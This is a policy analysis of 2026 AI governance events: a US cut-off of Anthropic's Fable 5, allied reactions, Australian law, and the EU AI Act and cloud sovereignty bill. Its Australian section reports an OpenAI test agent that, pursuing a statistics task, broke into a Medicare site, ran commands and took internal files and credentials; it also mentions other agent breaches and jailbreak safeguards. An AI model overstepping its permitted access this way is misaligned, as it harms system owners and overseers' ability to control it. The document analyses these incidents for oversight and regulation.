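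The political context made the government's reasons harder to believe. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a separate dispute, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity. These facts don't prove that the motive was political, but a foreign government trying to judge whether Fable 5 was dangerous had little other evidence.

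Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's own testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have quoted only the favorable part of CAISI's view, but if CAISI thought even the old safeguards were that strong, the case for pulling the model was weak.

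The improvement was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the older Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. The figure applies only to that technique and does not show how well Fable 5 will resist future ones. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms. They harm safety as well as annoying users, because programmers also look for flaws in code to make it secure.

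### The terms of the reversal

Anthropic promised the US government that before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to help test both. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power for the government's own testing and research.

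It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. This would have been useful in June, when one side was talking about a cyberweapon and the other about routine debugging. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low for added capability.

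Early testing of models and safeguards improves safety. But Anthropic made these promises to one government, which can still reimpose the controls. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had described early government access as voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they do not take part. The threat probably makes testing more dependable, since companies will be more reluctant to refuse, but it also leaves developers and their foreign customers dependent on the judgement of a few officials.

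Anthropic does not object to a government veto in principle. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. He wanted that power to come with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

### Reactions abroad

Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister stressed that AISI had tested both models before their release, and listed £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

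Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's own AI capability was the central question for national defence (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Al Carns, a Labour MP and former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the Mythos model. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

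French President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described the order as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). The French government saw a security risk in the cut-off itself, because allies need strong models to protect their water, energy and health networks (Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*, 2026). Paul Midy, a member of the National Assembly, asked how the French would feel if their nuclear deterrent depended on a decision by Trump (Midy, *Accès à Fable 5*).

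Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was calmer. He said "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canada would be wrong not to diversify (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). Carney, who used to run the central banks of Canada and England, compared dependence on a few models to the 2008 financial crisis (The Next Web, *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*).

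European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. He argued that these were a shared challenge, so emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission also saw the episode as further evidence of the need for technological sovereignty, eleven days after proposing a package of laws on the subject.

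The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study the effects of frontier AI on the economy and financial stability. At his closing press conference, Macron (2026) called for tighter regulation to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten cybersecurity. But he said the answer "cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies".

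The talks had not produced assured access by October. Reiners (2026) reports in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign a supply-chain agreement and made guaranteed access to chips and models his main request, but did not get it.

### The French Council's note

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, published the fullest early response from a public body, *Dependence Day?* (2026), on 15 June. It called the cut-off the arrival of a "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared, and gave two smaller precedents. In 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela to comply with a US order, and US sanctions have deprived Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, of American digital services. The Council thought a large or lasting cut-off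 of ordinary office software and cloud hosting was unlikely, but no longer considered the risk hypothetical.

The Council thinks Washington now treats language models as strategic assets, much as China does, and wanted to stop Chinese developers from copying Fable 5 by distillation. It offers no direct evidence for that motive and leaves out the reported jailbreak, which Anthropic had described publicly three days earlier.

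The Council worries more that AI is changing from a cheap product available to everyone into a scarce resource that a handful of companies and states control. It blames this partly on talk of catastrophic risk, which it calls part of a "well-known strategy" that large technology companies began. In its account, the companies present advanced AI as too dangerous for most people to have in order to justify keeping control of the technology and its income, and to hold back competitors and open-weight models. The Council adds that scientists are nowhere near a consensus on the danger. It says that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and the US government also distrust open-weight models. The Council objects because outsiders need open models to carry out independent audits, and because tools against child abuse images and disinformation would otherwise remain mostly under American control.

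A warning can be true even if a company profits from it, so the charge has to be checked against evidence about the danger. Such evidence exists for hacking. AISI, a public body with no model to sell, had watched Mythos Preview take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The Council has a better case about existential risk, on which scientists disagree, but it treats the two risks together. The companies and the government also didn't behave in June as they would be expected to if the charge were right. Anthropic insisted that the danger was small while the government called it grave, and the company lost its best product for over two weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

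People can warn of AI catastrophe without wanting a few companies in charge. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI, told Fortune that he feared a world divided between "two hegemons".

The Council makes a stronger case about the remedies that companies propose. Anthropic is drafting the common scale for jailbreaks with some of the largest technology firms, and expensive testing rules can keep smaller rivals out. Public testers independent of the companies would address that problem without anyone having to dismiss the risk. The note expresses regret that France has so few jobs for people who evaluate frontier models, which comes close to this proposal.

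Most of its proposals concern European industry. It calls for public bodies to favour European suppliers, for rules that make it easier to switch providers, and for efforts to recruit foreign engineers who have run into American restrictions. It also proposes reserving part of Europe's public supercomputers for frontier research, but sets no safety conditions for the resulting models.

### A working off switch, and the fear of it

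The order showed that a government can stop a widely used model within hours. That matters for safety because a plan for dealing with a dangerous model does little good if nobody can carry it out quickly.

The order worked because Anthropic is an American company that obeyed, and because the weights were on servers it controlled. Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws, but the government could not use an order to recall copies that people had already downloaded. Taking a product away from customers is also easier than stopping a model that resists, or one that a developer is using internally. The order did not stop Anthropic's American staff from running Fable 5. The episode is therefore evidence that a state can interrupt misuse of a commercial service, but much weaker evidence about whether it could deal with a loss of control.

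Most of the foreign politicians who commented worried more about Washington's power over the models than about what the models could do. Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis said Europe would face "digital colonization" without its own language models and open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). Regnier and Macron were partial exceptions, since both accepted that the risks were real and asked to share in managing them. Tugendhat's criticism is the clearest sign that the cut-off harmed safety, because he took it as a reason to give safety less weight.

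Reiners thinks the fear is exaggerated. He thinks the administration reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies could find cheaper ways than shutting down its most profitable companies. He is probably right about the motive, but it makes little difference to a hospital that has lost its software. His own article also describes tighter US controls on frontier models since the summer.

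Companies had begun to act on the fear within days. Alex Stamos, a security executive quoted by Tom's Hardware, said firms were rushing to sign backup contracts with non-American suppliers of open-weight models. Reiners expects cheap Chinese models to tempt Europeans for the same reason. If many users switch, they will move from models that one government can halt to models that nobody can recall. It is unclear how many have switched. Europe's drive for sovereignty began before June, so the order may have added to it but did not start it.

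Washington could have shown that a state can stop a model, and frightened its allies less, if it had published its evidence, told allied governments in advance and written rules for when it would intervene. Allies would still have depended on an American decision, but they would have had some way to tell a safety recall from a political quarrel.

### What a domestic model would have changed

For most users abroad, a domestic model would have made little difference in June. A British hospital that had been trying out Fable 5 could still use Opus 4.8, so it lost only the improvement between the two. A British or French model would have helped only if it was better than Opus 4.8, and no European developer had one. Mistral, the strongest, lagged behind the American companies. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage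 points, an all-out race to close it may not be worthwhile. She would rather see Europe build smaller, more efficient models and work with like-minded countries.

A weaker model might not have been enough for cyber defenders who relied on Mythos 5, since it may miss the flaws they need to find. They would have needed a domestic frontier model, which is the most expensive backup a country could build.

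A domestic model would be much more useful in a wider or longer cut-off that also covered older American models. Buying from several American companies would not protect a country against that. OpenAI's models partly made up for Europe's lack of Mythos in the spring, when withholding it was mainly Anthropic's choice, but OpenAI is subject to the same export law. According to Spencer Fane, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers after a request from the US government. A weaker model that a country can run itself would keep basic services going during such a cut-off, provided that hospitals and ministries had already tested switching to it.

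The French Council warns that hosting American services on French soil would not prevent a cut-off. A French model might also be exposed to an order from Washington if it ran on an American company's cloud.

If Europe had a model as capable as Fable 5, someone would eventually find a way past its safeguards too. Officials in Paris or London would then have to decide whether to shut down a national champion that their own hospitals relied on. Unlike Lutnick, they would answer to the people affected, and they could act without waiting for another government. But they would be under more pressure to leave the model running.

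## The OpenAI agent that breached an Australian government portal

On 19 June 2026, a week after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told the agent to break in, so this was a small loss of control rather than misuse. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency that runs the site. Australia has no frontier AI developer of its own, and its ability to respond depended on its laws and on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

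### What the agent did

*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account. The company was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never meant to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, but it had trouble finding them.

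The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It then turned to a site that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got into the non-public part of that system, ran commands, retrieved internal files and statistics, and wrote some files. According to OpenAI, it was looking for the spending figures the whole time.

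OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" because the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said nothing had compromised the system itself, which is hard to reconcile with an intruder running commands on it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor", and warned that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

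OpenAI's models had also retrieved material from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Institute of Health and Welfare. The company said that the models took no records about individuals, and that the material downloaded from the Institute appears to have been public already.

In its first email to the government about the Medicare site, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys that open a system). But its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but for those 18 days the email gave Australian officials false reassurance about whether they needed to change their keys.

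### Where the 83 days went

Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November show how the time was spent. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline.

OpenAI did not know for up to 54 days what its agent had done. It began checking old training and evaluation runs only after its agents breached the AI model host Hugging Face in July. The review covered billions of runs, and OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare breach by 12 August.

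The company then waited another 29 days. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was a mistake and that it is better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

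OpenAI sent its warning on 10 September to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare site, did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and its staff then spent several days confirming the problem. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told the public on 23 September, while in New York for the UN General Assembly.

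OpenAI took longer to notify other agencies. It told the crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticised the government, whose officials had well-tested procedures for malicious hacking but none designed to recognise an accident of this kind, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

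### What Australian law covered

As late as April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Those laws barely addressed cases in which a foreign company's software broke in by accident.

The main duties to report cyber incidents fall on the victim. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, operators of essential services must report the most serious incidents within 12 hours of becoming aware of them. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires businesses to report ransom payments. Neither law requires an AI developer to report what its model has done to somebody else. In this case the victim had not noticed the breach, so it could not report it.

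Privacy law did not require notification either. The Privacy Act 1988 requires an organisation to notify people when a breach of their personal information is likely to cause serious harm, but the agent took aggregate statistics, which are not personal information. Even if it had taken patients' records, the main duty to notify the patients would have fallen on the Australian agency that held the records.

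The critical infrastructure law gives the government wider powers, including powers to direct companies during a serious attack, but it is written for those who run Australian infrastructure. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, an advocacy submission on earlier security bills, asked for the definition of critical data assets to include AI systems and models. That change would bring some AI data centres in Australia under the law, but it would probably not have covered an experimental model that OpenAI was running for itself abroad.

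Criminal penalties were the most promising route, because Australia's computer offences can apply to acts abroad that have results in Australia. But intent is hard to prove. The basic offence of unauthorised access requires that a person meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says nobody there intended or authorised what the agent did. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether the company could face charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Several Australian AI experts called for a prosecution. When a journalist asked in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

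### What the government has proposed

The government was moving towards AI rules before it knew of the breach. In July it announced an Office of AI and national AI standards. *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) describes these mainly in terms of creative workers and data centres. The breach made safety and security a much larger part of the plan.

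On 10 November Albanese said a new law would create a regulator and set binding standards for every frontier AI company operating in Australia. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to let outsiders evaluate their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and rapidly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose "significant penalties". White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that developers would have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments.

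The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, though some commit it to very little. One is to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, and Albanese's announcement already goes further. Another is a suggested "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the harm.

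None of these duties was in force in early December 2026. The government plans to legislate in 2027. Until then, a developer that finds a similar breach can choose when to report it, unless another law applies.

Staffing is another problem. Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, a professional body, asked where the plan's skilled testers would come from. A law may give Australia's institute the access that Britain's AISI earned through its reputation, but the institute will still need people who can understand what they are shown.

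### Ownership and legal authority

If Australia had owned an excellent language model in June, OpenAI's agent would still have broken into the Medicare site. Banning OpenAI's products from every Australian ministry would not have kept the agent out either, because it came in over the internet and OpenAI was not selling the model to anyone. Owning AI protects a country against losing a service it relies on, but gives it no control over what other people's AI does to it.

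Legal authority over the developer is more relevant, though each proposed measure would have affected a different part of the delay. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days during which OpenAI knew about the breach but did not report it. It would not have shortened the previous 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Monitoring requirements, or a penalty large enough to make companies watch their agents more closely, might have. The Australian government was responsible for fixing the nine-day delay before the news reached the prime minister's office, and a named contact would have been enough.

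A safety institute with access to OpenAI's models might have helped less than expected, because institutes usually test models that are about to go on sale, and OpenAI never planned to sell this one. To catch the breach, testers would have needed records of agents' activity during training, which is far more intrusive than pre-sale testing. The proposed Australian rules apply to companies rather than products and cover development as well as deployment, whereas a law that covered only released models would have missed this incident.

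Heavy penalties also risk discouraging companies from searching thoroughly for breaches, since they could be prosecuted for whatever they find. OpenAI found the breach by searching its own old records, which it said in late September cost more than $500,000 a day. Australia could reduce that risk by punishing concealment and late reporting more severely than accidents that a company reports promptly, but that would weaken the incentive to prevent accidents.

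Better defences would have helped regardless of who owned the AI. Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". In May, the government told its agencies they could stay protected without the most advanced models if they fixed long-neglected basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The Medicare breach fits that advice, although the rapid review now also calls for agencies to use more AI in their defences. They could use foreign models for this, as long as they had access to them.

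### How much power Australia has over OpenAI

The obvious objection to Australia's plans is that an American developer could ignore them or leave. The EU can bind foreign developers because few of them want to lose its market, but Australia's market of about 28 million people is far smaller. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear before the inquiry in Sydney, which spared the company some of the attention. Enforcing a fine could also cause trouble with Washington. The breach has already complicated relations with the United States over technology, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026).

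OpenAI nevertheless responded quickly once the breach was public. Five days after Albanese's announcement, it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and eight days after that Kwon answered questions in Sydney. The company tightened network restrictions on its research models and expanded its monitoring. It also promised Australian governments and businesses credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. OpenAI said it would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic told the inquiry the same.

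It is hard to tell how much of OpenAI's response was due to Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so it would probably have told Services Australia eventually whatever the country's size. The apology and the trip to Sydney look more like responses to public pressure, which works best when an incident is embarrassing and new. Supporting a reporting law also commits OpenAI to little while the deadlines and fines are unsettled. A harder test will come when a regulator demands something OpenAI does not want to give, such as records from an unreleased model.

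OpenAI is also setting up a taskforce of Australian experts, none of them its employees, which will propose by the end of the year better ways to report such incidents. The rapid review recommends that the government engage with the taskforce. OpenAI's help is valuable because it knows more than anyone else about how its agents fail, but the government would be unwise to let a body that OpenAI created decide how soon OpenAI must report incidents.

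Australia does have some bargaining power. Developers want its land and renewable energy for data centres, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), although the projects face local opposition. The rapid review recommends encouraging frontier companies to bring research, training and safety work to Australia to "maximise leverage" over them. Staff and equipment in the country would be within a regulator's reach. But the government would also have jobs and investment to lose, which would give it a reason to be lenient if one of the company's agents breached a system again.

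## The EU's laws on AI safety and on technological sovereignty

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia hopes to pass in 2027. Its AI Act puts binding safety duties on foreign developers and lets the European Commission fine them or take their models off the market. The Act works because American companies want to sell in Europe. On 3 June 2026 the Commission also proposed a Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims to make Europe less dependent on those companies by replacing some foreign supply with European supply.

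### What the AI Act requires

The Act has taken effect in stages since August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, began to apply in August 2025. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

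Article 55 sets out these extra duties. A developer must test the model, partly by attacking it as an adversary would, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The duties deal mainly with misuse and loss of control. They also discourage racing, because a developer that skips the tests to launch first breaks the law.

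The EU's AI safety rules apply wherever the developer is based. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) explains that a company outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the European market.

### The Code of Practice

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a framework that states in advance which risks it will look for and how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it compares the test results with those limits and sends the AI Office a report. It must normally also let independent evaluators test the model.

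The chapter also requires a developer to assign responsibility for these risks within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that must be assigned: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. Whoever holds them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The division is meant to ensure that people other than those managing a risk also check it.

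If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning of it. OpenAI warned Australia of the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team wrote it up.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral have signed the Code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act, but has to demonstrate its compliance in some other way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information.

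### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Christoph describes three steps. The AI Office can first demand documents. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion.

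The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

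Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order". He also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

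The Commission's four months without a fine do not yet suggest that it is reluctant to impose one. It also enforces the Digital Services Act against large online platforms, and Christoph points out that its early cases under that law produced no fines in the first year either. Those cases still led platforms to take the rules more seriously.

A bigger problem is that the Act may not cover the summer's incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers argue that this exemption applies because the models escaped during tests, according to Constantin. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt. The Commission can still ask how a company contains the models it sells. But if the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover some of the clearest losses of control so far, and it would not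 cover a breach like the Medicare one either.

The duty to report incidents is also uncertain, because the Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without making clear how serious an incident has to be. OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The EU has the reporting duty that Australia lacked, but developers can still dispute when it applies.

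### How far market access reaches

Developers obey the Act because they would otherwise lose European customers. The EU loses this leverage if a company can do without those customers or if Europeans can get its model anyway.

Some companies do withhold products from the EU. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* reports that Apple launched its upgraded Siri without offering it in the EU, and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The Commission replied that the law does not stop Apple from launching new products, and that it had refused Apple's request for an 18-month exemption. The case supports the argument that strict rules drive developers away, but it concerned rules on making products work together, not AI safety. The AI Act has had less of this effect so far, since the largest American developers signed the Code and still sell in Europe. Leicht, among others, criticises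 the attempt to regulate American developers from abroad.

Withholding a model from the EU market can also leave Europe less protected. Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on that market, so the Commission had little leverage over the company while the EU's cybersecurity agency waited for access to it.

Downloadable models are also hard to withdraw. CEPS recounts that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of the Chinese developer releasing a model in January 2025, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. The Act applies fully to an open-weight model that poses systemic risk, but an order to withdraw it would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. CEPS proposes putting duties on the sites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub. That would make a dangerous model harder to find, though people could still share copies in other ways.

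### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The sovereignty package has four parts: a new Chips Act, an open-source strategy, a plan for AI in energy, and the Cloud and AI Development Act, which matters most here. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* defines technological sovereignty as Europe's ability to "develop, control and scale" its critical technologies. This definition is closer to ownership than to legal authority. In *72 mentions of "sovereignty," zero definitions*, Szczepanski (2026) complains that the Cloud and AI Development Act uses the word 72 times without defining it.

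Three foreign companies hold more than 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). EU suppliers' share fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries that foreign laws could force these three companies to hand over data or interrupt services. It wants to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and make public bodies buy cloud services that meet one of four "assurance levels".

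The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list what a supplier must show at each level. The requirements are cumulative, so a supplier at level 3 must also meet those for levels 1 and 2.

| Level | Main things a supplier must show | Can a US-owned supplier qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU; equipment and customer data in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise; up-to-date cybersecurity | Yes |
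| 2 | Staff and technical support in the EU; a cybersecurity certificate where a scheme exists; no use of the data to train foreign AI; safeguards against foreign interference | Yes, if an independent auditor accepts the safeguards |
| 3 | Staff who are EU citizens; no control by a foreign country or company | Only if the Commission has approved the United States |
| 4 | A higher cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over how the software develops | No |

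Suppliers assess themselves for level 1, while the higher levels require an independent audit every year. At level 2, an American-owned supplier must prove that neither its parent company nor the US government can read customers' data or disrupt the service. It must also show that its parent cannot make it apply foreign sanctions or embargoes that European law does not accept. Meeting these requirements is difficult because the parent still has to obey American law. The supplier would need to separate its European business so thoroughly that an order to the parent could not take effect there.

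For level 3, the Commission can approve only countries that cannot legally force a supplier to interrupt its service and have no measures that hold back the latest technology. In June, the US government forced Anthropic to interrupt its customers' service and kept the latest technology from them. It has not given up its claim to that power, so approving the United States would be hard to justify at present. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that the level a supplier can reach depends less on its engineering than on who owns it and where. This is clearly true of levels 3 and 4, but engineering still matters at level 2.

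None of the levels covers hardware. A level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips, so it would be safe from an order to switch off the software but not from a ban on selling it new chips.

National governments decide which public work needs which level. They must identify the activities that help preserve "public order" in defence, policing and the courts, and in sectors such as health, energy and transport. These activities need level 2, 3 or 4, and other public bodies need level 1. The Commission can overrule a government that sets the level too low. Private companies don't have to meet any of these levels for now, even if they run a power grid.

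The bill is not yet law. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council have an equal say over it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) expects the levels to be one of the main points of dispute. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, supports the bill but wants it to stay open to trusted partners (*Cloud & AI Development Act*). The rules would apply a year after the law enters into force, and public bodies that have to change supplier would have up to 12 months to switch. GMF points out that Donald Trump will have left office before many of the provisions take effect.

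### A hospital choosing a cloud

Suppose the bill has passed and a public hospital in Spain wants a cloud service to store patient records, with an AI model to summarise them. An American-owned supplier with a Spanish subsidiary offers the service with a frontier model, and a smaller European company offers it with an open-weight model that runs on the company's own servers.

The Spanish government first decides whether the hospital's work helps preserve public order. It has to consider how sensitive the data are and what would happen if a foreign government obtained them or if the service stopped. If the government settles on level 1, the hospital can choose either supplier. At level 2 it can still choose the American one, provided the auditor accepts the safeguards. At level 3 only the European company qualifies, unless the Commission has approved the United States. In exceptional cases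 the hospital can itself decide to use a service that lacks the required level, if it can show that no approved service is adequate or that the cost would be disproportionate.

The level would matter in a cut-off like the one in June. Janas reports in *Washington, Anthropic, and the AI kill switch* that some European hospitals had been piloting American AI for core operations. With the American supplier, a hospital might keep access to its patient records but lose the frontier model. Level 2 would help somewhat, because it requires suppliers to have a written plan for replacing important foreign software if a foreign government restricts it. With the European supplier, the model would keep running.

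The hospital could not use the levels to judge which model is safer. The criteria cover cybersecurity in detail, but not whether a model gives accurate answers, resists misuse or stays under control. If the European company's model is too small to count as a systemic risk, the AI Act's strictest duties do not apply to it either. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A hospital could therefore reach level 4 with a model that no safety institute has examined.

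### Whether helping European developers has weakened safety

In November 2023, before the Act passed, France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models, partly out of concern for young companies such as Mistral. This was the clearest attempt to weaken the Act's duties for the sake of European developers. The final law kept binding duties, but the strictest apply only to the most capable models and so don't affect most small European developers.

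The recent postponement of the high-risk rules also helps European business, though American companies benefit as well. The Commission argued that technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready. The postponed rules concern particular uses of AI, so the delay has little effect on the control of catastrophic risk. The duties on frontier models and the powers to enforce them started on time.

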